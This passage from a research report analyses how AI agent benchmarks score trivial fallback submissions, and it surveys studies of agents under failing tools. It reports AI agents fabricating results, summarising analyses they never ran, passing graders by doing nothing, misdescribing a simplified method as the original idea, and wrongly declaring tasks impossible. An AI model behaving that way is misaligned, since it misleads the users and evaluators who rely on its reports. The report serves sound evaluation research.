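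The result depends on a good choice of *s*₀. The right choice is less obvious in forecasting contests, which were not among the ten contests that Tam and colleagues analysed. The Wikipedia contest's sample rows forecast zero visits, which gives the maximum error of 2 on every day with any visits. If an evaluator set *s*₀ = 2 and the gold threshold were 0.36, the 30-day median, with an error of 0.404, would score 97, even if the agent had chosen it without testing. If *s*₀ were 0.462, the error of repeating the last observed value, the median would score 57. The do-nothing submission should therefore be the strongest prediction that takes no real modelling, which may be much better than the placeholder file.

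Normalised gain also depends on how far apart the two reference scores are. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the do-nothing log loss is 1.096 and the gold threshold is 0.984. Improving the log loss by 0.01 adds about 9 points to the normalised gain there, but less than 2 in the iceberg contest. Using a perfect score as the upper reference would make the scale harder to interpret, because the gold threshold in the chatbot contest is only 10% of the way from do-nothing to perfect.

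A benchmark needs a rule for scores below zero, because a few confident wrong probabilities can make the log loss far worse than the do-nothing score. If a missing file counts as 0 and a bad model as −50, an agent does better by submitting nothing. Tam and colleagues largely avoid this problem by starting every run from a chance-level solution and keeping the best valid attempt. Each run should therefore have a valid file from the start, which would make the valid-submission rate useless in their set-up. A benchmark that grades one final file could instead treat every negative score as zero.

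Medals can be more informative near the top of the scale. On 22 of the easier MLE-bench competitions, Tam and colleagues' agent averaged 98.1, against about 97 for AIDE and 96 for OpenEvolve. Their agent won ten gold medals, and the other two won seven each.

### Reasons to keep the valid-submission rate

A run without a valid file leaves the user with nothing, however good the agent's ideas were. Producing one also takes engineering work, especially for smaller models. Ko and colleagues collected 497,056 programs that agents had written for the 17 competitions and found that 52.3% crashed and another 7.0% ran out of time or stopped early.

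They also tested how much this affects the final score. At 153 points in recorded runs, a small open-weight model wrote four candidate programs. Compared with choosing among all four at random, choosing among those predicted to work raised the share of valid files from 26.1% to 41.9% and the mean percentile from 10.9 to 16.4. Ranking the remaining programs by predicted score added only 0.7 points. For an agent whose programs usually fail, getting more of them to run may be the quickest way to improve.

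Averaging only the valid files, without the rate, can make an agent look better by leaving out the runs where its file is missing. This happened with UCB, another guided version of AIDE, which favours candidates whose outcome the predictor is unsure about. UCB had missing files in six of the eight-hour runs. Its valid files averaged the 51.1st percentile and Fusion's the 49.1st, but on the 44 runs where both produced a valid file, the averages were nearly equal, at 52.1 and 52.2.

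The rate also depends on the scaffold. In three of those six failed runs, all on cleaning scanned documents, the agent produced one correctly formatted candidate, but a reviewing model rejected its validation score, so the scaffold submitted nothing. If the scaffold had submitted a constant prediction in all six, UCB's valid-submission rate would have risen from 88.2% to 100% without any additional modelling.

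### Running a do-nothing agent on the benchmark

An evaluator can check a measure by using it to score an agent that does no work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) applied this check to τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and changing a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse them, so the grader counts an unchanged database as correct.

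An agent that returns empty responses leaves the database unchanged, just as a correct refusal does, and the grader could not distinguish the two. The agent therefore passed all the impossible requests, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Its 38% score on the airline tasks was higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues turned this and other faults into a checklist, and found limitations in the reporting of all ten benchmarks they assessed. One item asks developers to publish the results of trivial agents. MLE-bench met every reporting item except this one. Publishing those results would have taken little extra work, since Chan and colleagues had already scored the sample submissions to check their new test sets.

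An agent could raise its valid-submission rate on MLE-bench to 100% by renaming the sample files. Zhu and colleagues accepted the benchmark's leaderboard positions as hard to exploit, which seems right for medals.

Benchmark maintainers have since fixed some of the faults. According to the *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks on Princeton HAL, an agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems. HAL also offers a cleaned set of the other 26. It excluded tasks for reasons including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and unclear instructions. It did not exclude tasks merely because the request was impossible, so an agent that does nothing may still pass some of those that remain. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, τ-bench's maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 as τ³-bench and marked the original repository as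 outdated.

Tam and colleagues found a similar fault in KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors and the grader compares the code's output with a reference. In three problems, the reference output is always zero or practically zero. One of them reduces each row to a single number and then subtracts the row's mean, which is that same number. Code that just returns zeros passes these problems, so they left them out.

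*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the checklist to tasks in which agents try to improve on published scientific models. A separate agent computes the scores on held-out data, and another checks each trajectory for attempts to game the evaluation. The comparisons include the reproduced published model and a baseline that only tunes the existing method's settings. The tuning baseline is a stricter test than a do-nothing agent because it shows how much an agent could gain without a new idea.

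### What a benchmark report should include

These numbers would let a reader tell agents A and B apart:

- **The valid-submission rate, split into *g* and *f*.** For B, this is 85%, made up of 45% real models and 40% fallbacks. The report should also state how the evaluators told them apart, which usually requires reading trajectories.
- **The mean normalised score over all tasks.** Missing files count as zero, and the report lists *s*₀ and the gold threshold for each task.
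- **The share of valid files that score close to *s*₀.** Evaluators can calculate this without reading any trajectories. It gives a rough first estimate of *f*, although it also includes real models that learned nothing useful.
- **The mean percentile and the medal rate.** These compare the agent with human competitors, and the medal rate helps to separate strong agents.
- **The number of runs per task and the variation between them.** With 51 runs, a single gold medal changes the gold rate by 2 points.
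- **The same measures for a do-nothing agent.** If it has a valid-submission rate of 100% and a normalised score of 0, readers can see how little a valid file proves.

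## How often do agents submit trivial fallbacks?

Nie and colleagues do not separate real models from fallbacks in DSGym's valid-submission rate, but their results put limits on how common fallbacks could have been. They also labelled what went wrong in the runs of three LLMs.

### DSGym's results on the hard competitions

Nie and colleagues tested ten models on the prediction tasks, all dating from 2025 or earlier. Every model used the same scaffold, DSGym's default agent, at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a later study that reran the benchmark, describes the original results it quotes as single-attempt runs. The three GPT-5.1 rows differ in how much the model reasons before it acts.

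| Model | Valid | Above median | Medal | Valid but not above median (competitions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 85.7% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 30 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 81.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 31 |
| GPT-5.1 (none) | 69.0% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 26 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 52.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 4.8% | 0% | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 34 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 66.7% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 25 or 26 |
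| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 64.3% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 26 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 69.0% | 0% | 0% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.2% | 7.1% | 2.4% | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 40.5% | 0% | 0% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, assuming they cover 42 competitions. The hard split has 54, but nearly all the figures fit a total of 42. For example, 85.7% is 36 out of 42, while the closest shares possible with 54 are 85.2% and 87.0%. One competition is therefore worth 2.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the median in two competitions and GPT-5.1 (high) in six.

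Some of the missing 12 may be competitions that have only a public leaderboard, since Nie and colleagues report results on the private one. Naik and colleagues mention two such competitions, Digit Recognizer in the hard split and Titanic in the easy split. Most of the easy-split figures also fit a total of 36 competitions instead of 38, although a few fit 37 or 38.

Two of the above-median rates are not consistent with a denominator of 42 competitions either. The 10.3% for GPT-5.1 without reasoning is 3 out of its 29 valid submissions, and would be 7.1% if divided by 42, as other models' rates are. Qwen3-Coder's 5.9% is not consistent with a denominator of 42 or with its 28 valid submissions.

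With so few competitions, chance has a large effect on these rates. The 95% confidence interval for the above-median rate is about 1% to 16% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% to 28% for GPT-5.1 (high). The table is good evidence that these agents rarely beat the median on hard tasks, but weak evidence about which of them did so most often.

### Weak models and fallbacks in the same gap

If no fallback beat the median, the last column of the table gives the maximum number of fallbacks. For Claude Sonnet 4, that maximum is 34 files, or 81% of the competitions.

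The true number of trivial fallbacks could be far lower, since Naik and colleagues describe several trained models whose valid submissions scored below the median. In a contest on finding salt deposits in seismic images, their agent trained a neural network that labels every pixel and reached the 10th percentile. Later attempts with stronger networks reached the 34th to 37th percentiles. In a contest on telling icebergs from ships, a tree-based model trained on hand-made image statistics reached the 22nd percentile.

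A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign either. GPT-5 (medium) has the smallest gap of the large models, mainly because it produced no valid file in 20 of the 42 competitions.

Results on easier tasks help show what else contributes to the gap. The table below compares two agents on DSGym's easy split, MLE-bench Lite (22 competitions from MLE-bench) and the hard split.

| Task set | Claude Sonnet 4: valid | Above median | GPT-5.1 (high): valid | Above median |
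|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy split | 100% | 36.1% | 100% | 75.0% |
| MLE-bench Lite | 90.9% | 22.7% | 90.9% | 45.5% |
| Hard split | 85.7% | 4.8% | 85.7% | 14.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 still has a gap of 64 points on the easy split, but few of the files in that gap can have been constant predictions. Its mean percentile on this split was 44.4. If the 13 files that beat the median averaged the 75th percentile, the other 23 averaged about the 27th, much higher than a constant would normally reach in a contest on tidy tables. Even if the 13 averaged the 90th percentile, the other 23 would have averaged about the 19th.

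Nie and colleagues do not report percentiles for the hard split, so the same check can't be done there. Naik and colleagues multiply the easy-split percentiles by the valid-submission rate before comparing them with their own percentiles, which count missing files as zero. This lowers GPT-5 (medium) from 53.5 to about 40, below Claude Sonnet 4, which it leads by nine points in the published figures.

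For GPT-5.1 (medium), the two printed runs also give a lower limit. The model produced 34 valid files on the hard split, and three of them beat the median. If Nie and colleagues scored these same runs for the table, the car-pose file is one certain fallback, and the web-traffic medians account for one of the three above-median results. In that case, between 2.4% (1 of 42) and 74% (31 of 42) of competitions ended in a fallback, if the other two above-median files contained real models.

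### What the failure labels count

Nie and colleagues also sorted runs by type of failure, for GPT-5.1 (medium), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B. They used four categories:

- **Environment access restrictions:** the agent ran out of time or tried to install a library that the environment did not allow.
- **API incompatibilities:** the agent's code did not match the installed version of a library, for instance because it used an argument that no longer exists.
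- **Low-effort heuristics:** the agent settled for a simplistic baseline instead of attempting a robust model.
- **Benign or other:** the run succeeded or fitted none of the other categories.

The only count in the paper's text is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 37 environment restrictions on the hard split, far more than the other two models. The paper also reports that Qwen3 used low-effort heuristics notably more often on the hard split than on the easy one, and interprets this as a tendency to choose the easiest route when a task is complex.

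The two printed runs show that the third category, low-effort heuristics, can't be read as a count of trivial fallbacks. Nie and colleagues give "median pose" as an example of a low-effort heuristic, but they classify the car-pose run, which submitted a median pose, under environment access restrictions, presumably because the trouble began when cv2 was missing. They classify the web-traffic run under low-effort heuristics, although the agent compared four forecasts on held-out data and beat the median.

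The categories overlap because the first two describe what went wrong and the third describes how the agent responded. An agent that lacks a library and then submits a median fits two of them, and the definitions include no rule for choosing between them. The third category can therefore miss fallbacks that followed a technical error. It can also include sensible baselines, so the count could be higher or lower than the true number of trivial fallbacks.

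A run labelled as an environment restriction can still produce a valid file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had valid submissions in 30 of 42 competitions, leaving 12 without one. If each run received a single label, at least 25 of the 37 runs labelled as environment restrictions produced a valid file. Even if the labels cover all 54 competitions and the agent failed in all 12 extra ones, at least 13 did. Those files might contain constants, simplified models or good models that the agent built after solving the environment problem.

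Giving each run two labels, one for the obstacle and one for what the agent finally submitted, would remove the overlap. The car-pose run would then be labeled as a missing library followed by a constant, and the web-traffic run as a tested baseline with no obstacle.

The error labels for DSGym's data-analysis questions have a similar problem, because none of them covers giving up and guessing. For each of four models, Nie and colleagues sampled 50 failed runs on general questions and 50 on biology questions. They assigned each run a main type of error, which could be domain knowledge, statistics, planning, instruction-following or coding. When GPT-5.1 ran out of time and answered with the first gene on its list, they recorded a statistical-knowledge error and a planning error.

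### IDA-Bench

In *IDA-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in an earlier generation of models, using a different kind of test. They selected 25 demanding notebooks from 15,108 recent Kaggle notebooks, which combine code with its output. A second language model simulates a user who knows how the notebook's author solved the problem, and gives the agent instructions step by step. The agent has up to 30 exchanges with this user and 200 seconds to run each piece of code.

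A run succeeds if it scores at least as well as a cleaned-up version of the original notebook. This baseline is one person's result, so it isn't comparable with a leaderboard median. Agents should be able to match it, because the simulated user can pass on the notebook author's choices of features and settings.

| Model | Valid submission | Reached the human baseline | Valid but below the baseline (of 25 tasks) |
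|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 100% | 40% | 15 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 96% | 40% | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 24% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 40% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 12% | 14 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12% | 4% | 2 |

Each task counts for four percentage points, so the three models that scored 40% each reached the baseline on ten tasks. Claude 3.7 produced a valid file on every task but fell short of the baseline on 15.

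Much of this gap probably reflects poor instruction-following, which Li and colleagues set out to test. In one run, the user advised Claude 3.7 to compress word-level and character-level features separately before combining them. The agent dismissed the advice and submitted results from an earlier model. It stopped too soon, but its submission did come from a real model.

Another run is closer to a trivial fallback. DeepSeek-R1 submitted the median of the training data in the first round, then used group medians for the rest of the conversation instead of building a model with more features. Li and colleagues classify this as sticking to a premature attempt. The case only partly fits the definition of a trivial fallback, because group medians vary with the inputs and the paper describes no failed library or timeout that made the agent abandon a better plan. Li and colleagues present the run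 as an example and do not count how often this happened.

OpenAI o3 failed differently, producing three valid files in 25 tasks and writing about one piece of code per run. Li and colleagues found that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes summarised analyses they had never run and made up numerical results. A low valid-submission rate can therefore come from fabrication as well as from failed attempts at the task.

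### Newer results

In October 2026, Naik and colleagues published new results for all 54 hard competitions. Their agent used Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, and made five attempts at each competition. They compared DSGym's set-up with one that keeps the agent's files between attempts, and also added a second agent that reviews the work. For each competition, they kept the attempt with the best Kaggle score, which the agent never saw.

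| Set-up | Valid | Above median | Medal | Mean percentile | Valid but not above median (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGym | 68.5% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 21.3 | 31 |
| Files kept between attempts | 81.5% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 25.5 | 34 |
| Files kept, plus a reviewing agent | 90.7% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 36.1 | 31 |

The gap in the last column, again calculated from the published rates, is the same for the first and third set-ups, although the third beat the median in three times as many competitions. The reviewing agent and the saved files helped the agent submit in more competitions and do better in them. These two improvements cancelled out in the gap, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have missed both.

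These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. In DSGym's set-up, only 36.3% of individual attempts were valid, about half the best-of-five figure. The published above-median rate for individual attempts, 11.8%, is too high to be a share of all 270 attempts. Only six competitions had any attempt above the median, so with five attempts each, at most 30 attempts (11.1%) could have been above it. The published figure probably leaves out competitions with no valid attempt.

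Naik and colleagues also measured simplicity bias, but they define it more broadly than this report does, to include stopping at the first working pipeline without exploring stronger models. Two of the reviewer's 19 criteria cover it: whether the agent tried and combined varied models, and whether it changed direction when similar experiments stopped helping. With the criteria held fixed, agents failed these in 68–84% of attempts across the easy and hard splits.

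This rate is much higher than the rate of trivial fallbacks could be on the easy split, where the same agents' best attempts beat the median in 87% of competitions. An attempt fails a criterion if the reviewer marks it down even once, at any point. An agent that trained three similar tree-based models and submitted the best one could fail both criteria even though its predictions were nowhere near constant.

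Counting constant files would give a narrower measure but would also include some accidents. In a contest on recognising spoken commands, Naik and colleagues' agent classified all 158,538 test clips as "unknown" because a wrong file path made every clip load as silence. The run showed no error. This was a bug rather than a trivial fallback, since the agent had not given up on its model, but the submission looks the same.

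Format checks have become more detailed but still accept trivial submissions. Zhou and colleagues require that the grader can read and score the file. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical prediction tasks, also rejects duplicate identifiers, probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, and survival curves that rise over time. A file that gives every patient the same probability passes all of these checks. The benchmark does report a simple baseline model's scores next to the agents' scores, so readers can see when an agent has done no better than the baseline.

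In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé and colleagues (2025) analysed 11,000 trajectories, the most of any of these studies, from agents using six language models on MLE-bench's 75 competitions. They extracted the type of model that the agent planned to build in each of its first few ideas. The three stronger language models planned an average of 3.5 different types in their first five ideas, and the three weaker ones planned 2.8. Researchers can therefore classify modelling choices on a large scale, but this study classified only plans, and an agent that plans a neural network may still submit the median as its prediction for every row.

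None of these studies counts trivial fallbacks directly, and Qwen3-Coder-Next is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The tightest upper limit on fallbacks by recent agents comes from scores that Tam and colleagues reported for 22 of the easier MLE-bench competitions. The scores are normalised so that the gold threshold is 100 and a do-nothing submission gets about 0. Three agent systems averaged between 96 and 98, and one fallback would lower a system's average by about 4.5 points. Each system can therefore have ended with at most one fallback, unless its other scores were well above the gold threshold. This limit does not apply to a single attempt at a hard competition, because these competitions were comparatively easy and the agents kept the best of many attempts at each.

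## Does a failing tool make an agent settle for less?

Nie and colleagues attribute simplicity bias partly to technical problems. The car-pose run fits this explanation, because the agent submitted a constant after the cv2 import failed.

But Nie and colleagues did not run the same competition with cv2 installed, so we can't tell whether the agent would then have built a real model. Hard competitions also need unusual libraries and long computations, and an agent would fail at many of them even if all its tools worked. Errors and fallbacks could therefore occur together without one causing the other. To test whether errors cause fallbacks, researchers have to break a tool on purpose and see what changes.

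### Nine ways to break a tool

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests agents on 30 multi-step tasks involving files, databases, a small web server and a command line. Every task has a checkable answer and a second way to reach it. A program intercepts one particular tool call and makes it fail in one of nine ways. Three of the faults (a timeout, a network error and a locked database) have a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while the other six are permanent.

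Four agents attempted each task three times under every fault that applied to it, with up to 20 steps per run, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model compared each final answer with the truth and marked the run as correct, a fabrication, or an honest failure. Runs that gave no result counted as honest failures.

| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure | Fabrications as a share of all failures |
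|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but when it failed, it asserted a wrong answer about half the time. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults but report only the faulted runs, so the table doesn't show how many of these failures the faults caused. Llama-3.1-8B may have failed many of the tasks even without the faults.

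The results also varied by fault:

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data comes back | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
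| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led to the most fabrication. In one example, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate is probably too low for runs like this one, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the fault fired, it could not degrade the kind of output the tool returned. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was 56%.

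Agents that were denied access to a file mostly admitted failure, partly because the experiment did not let them change the file's permissions, which was the obvious fix. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. A capable agent that reports failure may therefore be responding sensibly to a problem it isn't allowed to fix.

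Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more for fabrication than the choice of agent. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variance and agent choice explains 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues propose a mechanism they call **silent ingestion**, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and builds its answer on them. A truncated table is easier to mistake for valid data than an error message such as "permission denied", because the table can look complete.

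They support this partly by counting how often agents retried a call that had visibly failed, in runs with permanent faults.

| Retries of the same call | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% | 129 |

Agents fabricate most often in the first row, which counts against the idea that they invent answers after many retries. But the table is weak evidence that retrying keeps an agent honest. Calls that return partial data never visibly fail, so runs with those calls are almost automatically counted in the first row. Without them, the fabrication rate in that row would be about 15%. After a denied permission or a login request, the rate was between 11% and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried.

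A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed only what the broken tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues broke the same call in each of 27 tasks, so that it returned a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or an explicit denial.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| An empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
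| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

In this experiment, agents settled for a bad answer less often when the failure was obvious. They fabricated less and answered correctly more often after a denial than after partial data, presumably because the denial prompted more of them to take the second route. The rate of honest failure hardly changed. The fabrication rate fell from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B.

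Written reasoning seems to help agents notice the problem. When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without writing out their reasoning first, the rate of correct answers stayed almost the same (45.5%), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The rate of honest failure fell by about as much, so agents that could not solve a task were more likely to make up an answer. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38% to 52%.

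Instructing the agent never to invent values cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but did not reduce it with partial data (38% before, 40% after). An agent that has not detected the missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction. Even adding a second model to monitor the agent's work reduced fabrication on partial data only to 32.1%.

### Empty results and weakened requests

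An empty result can mean that nothing matches or that the tool could not interpret the query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) studied this problem on live commercial data services. In one people-search service, a query for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same query with "vice_president" returned no people and no error message.

Twelve language models received ordinary requests and could make up to four rounds of tool calls. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The agent tried a different value in only 11 of these and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, it told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model said that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number that did not come from the tool.

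The zero recovery rate doesn't show that the agents lacked persistence. Some of them searched for people in "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the service filed these people under "it" and its documentation did not list that term. More synonyms of the same kind would not have helped. When Li and colleagues wrote the accepted terms into the tool's formal description, the failures on this parameter fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. (The authors are affiliated with Monid, the company that relayed the calls.)

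Another of their cases is closer to settling for less. They asked for certified pre-owned cars from a service whose documentation described a vehicle's condition as "used or new". In all 23 attempts, the models searched for used cars. The service had a separate code for certified cars, and the models used it once the tool's description listed it. Nothing had failed in the original attempts. The models had weakened the request to fit the documented options, and they received 21 plausible results that did not answer it.

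### Giving up early

Other researchers have seen agents stop after errors they did notice. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set agents 47 tasks in simulated applications for messaging, shopping, share trading and other work. The agents had more than 300 tools, some of which failed at random. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a success rate of 55.3%, compared with 93.6% for people using the same tools.

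The researchers describe a pattern they call "strategic defeatism", in which an agent treats a temporary glitch as permanent and politely explains why the task is impossible. They saw it especially in GPT-5.1, the model from the car-pose run, which succeeded on only 19.1% of tasks. It averaged 2.6 successful tool calls per task, compared with about 10 each for Gemini 3 Flash and people.

Errors can explain only part of this result. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.33 failed or malformed calls per task, so at most a third of its runs contained one, but 81% of all its runs were unsuccessful. If that average includes the random failures, giving up after an error accounts for at most about two-fifths of the unsuccessful runs. In the rest, GPT-5.1 stopped early or went wrong without encountering an error.

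In research projects, an agent can settle for less and still build something. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a set of agents attempt four machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript, and three attempts failed. One common problem was **implementation drift**, where the coding agent met a technical obstacle and gradually moved towards a simpler, more familiar design.

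In one project, the agent was supposed to combine a learned simulation of an uncertain environment with a planner that runs a tree search over possible future actions. The main idea was to train the two together. The training code passed whole batches of situations to the planner, which was designed to handle one at a time, and after an hour training had completed less than 1% of the required steps. The jobs kept hitting the cloud service's time limit. The agent then replaced the tree search with an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It described the new version as "vastly more efficient".

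The agent still trained a model and disclosed the change, so this was not a trivial fallback. The obstacle was also real, since Trehan and Chopra judge the plan infeasible within its limit of six hours on one graphics processor, and one of the outside experts they consulted had warned about the amount of computing required. The agent's mistake was to keep presenting the work as a test of the original idea. A reviewing agent later pointed out that the project's name no longer described its method.

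In another project, a single error in the code for a comparison model led the agent to make a series of simplifications, and the agent never found the cause of the error. Drift also occurred without timeouts, for instance when the agent had to fit a complex program into one file. These cases cover only four ideas, with few repeated runs and no comparison runs without the obstacles, so they show that drift happens but not how often technical trouble causes it.

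### Searching for too long

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found that most agents keep using a useless search tool, which suggests that failing tools don't generally make agents give up. They gave seven agents questions that require combining two facts, a small set of documents to search, and a limit of eight actions. In the condition most relevant here, every search returned a paragraph about something else.

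After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result was useful. They asked in a copy of the conversation so that the question could not influence the run. The agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer in at most 7% of cases. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292 questions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 used up all its actions on 282 of 284 such questions. When the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of them. The same model asserted wrong answers in 19% of the runs with broken tools, so its response to failure depends heavily on the setting. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped more readily, but still ran out of actions on 29 of 65 such questions.

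Agents might stop because of the evidence or simply because time has passed. Zhang and colleagues separated these by comparing runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful).

Δ should be positive for an agent that gives up on a source because it keeps failing, and is zero for one that stops at a fixed step. Without special instructions, the four open-weight models with a reported Δ had values between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative value can also mean that an agent answers because it found something useful earlier. The researchers therefore fitted a second statistical model that accounts for this, and again found that additional useless results did not make stopping more likely.

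Adding a slower backup search tool that always worked helped only some agents. Qwen3-32B had switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had done so on only 17%. Llama's success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. The car-pose agent similarly missed the substitutes for cv2, although it did get an error message.

More reasoning did not make the agents better at judging when to stop. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions where the search tool never worked, up from 11% with it off. But on 47% of questions where the tool recovered after two failures, it also answered before seeing any real result. Its average success still rose from 46% to 54%, because many of its answers from memory were correct.

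These results are evidence against a general tendency to give up when tools fail. But they come from question answering, mostly with small models, and the broken tool returned irrelevant text instead of an error. Searching again also takes the agent very little effort, whereas replacing a missing library may require writing and debugging new code.

### When an honest report earns nothing

A missing library produces a visible error, so the closest faults in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment are a command that exits with an error and a resource that is not found. After these faults, agents recovered in 56–59% of runs, reported failure or gave no result in 30–33%, and fabricated an answer in 11%. On this evidence, an agent without cv2 would most often find another way to do the task, and would otherwise usually report failure or give no result rather than fabricate an answer.

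A prediction contest gives no credit for reporting failure, but it accepts a constant prediction as a valid submission, and an agent can nearly always produce one. In *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of real-world data-science problems, a failure to load the data could end the whole task because modelling could not start. The car-pose agent could still fill in a submission file because the median pose required only the training labels. The contest format may therefore lead agents to submit trivial fallbacks when they would otherwise have honestly reported failure. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested it on prediction tasks.

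One comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports this indirectly. In one condition, they told the agents that they could answer from their own knowledge, that they had eight actions, and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. They also showed the agents a countdown. The table gives the results for 300 questions on which the search tool never worked.

| Agent | Answers without these instructions | Answers with them | Correct answers with them |
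|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 156 | 175 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 215 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 235 | 61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 298 | 99 |

Llama-3.1-8B went from 4 answers to 215, of which 198 were wrong. Permission to answer from memory had little effect on this model by itself, so the limit, the countdown or the scoring rule must have caused most of the increase, but the experiment did not separate these three. Some of Qwen3-8B's answers were just the word "answer", copied from the template in the instructions, which is much like submitting a contest's sample file.

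Guessing was sensible because that rule penalized a wrong answer no more than a missing one. The three smaller models also gave most of their answers on the last action, after using up their searches. Submitting a constant prediction is equally reasonable as a last resort in a contest.

To test the inference directly, researchers could vary both the tool and the reward on the same prediction tasks. They would choose tasks on which an agent normally builds a real model with a certain library, and confirm that a good solution without the library fits within the time limit. They would then run the agent under four conditions:

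| | Only a valid file earns credit | A documented report of failure earns more than a constant |
|---|---|---|
| **Library installed** | A | B |
| **Library missing** | C | D |

A report would have to earn much less reward than a real model, so that the agent still had a reason to try to build one. On the normalised scale, a report might earn 10 points, compared with 0 for a constant prediction and 100 for a gold-medal score.

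If missing tools cause fallbacks, C should have more fallbacks than A. If the reward leads agents to submit fallbacks instead of honestly reporting failure, D should have fewer fallbacks than C, more honest reports, and about the same share of real models. If D instead has more real models, the reward is affecting how hard the agent tries. Researchers could also run a group with a library removed that the task doesn't need, to test whether changing the environment has an effect of its own.

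About 62 independent runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in fallbacks from 10% to 30%. Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent, so the researchers would need more runs, spread over many tasks. They could also add a condition in which the training file silently loses half its rows. If silent ingestion carries over to prediction tasks, most agents would train a real model on the remaining half without mentioning the missing rows.

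## Why might an agent stop at the first submission that works?

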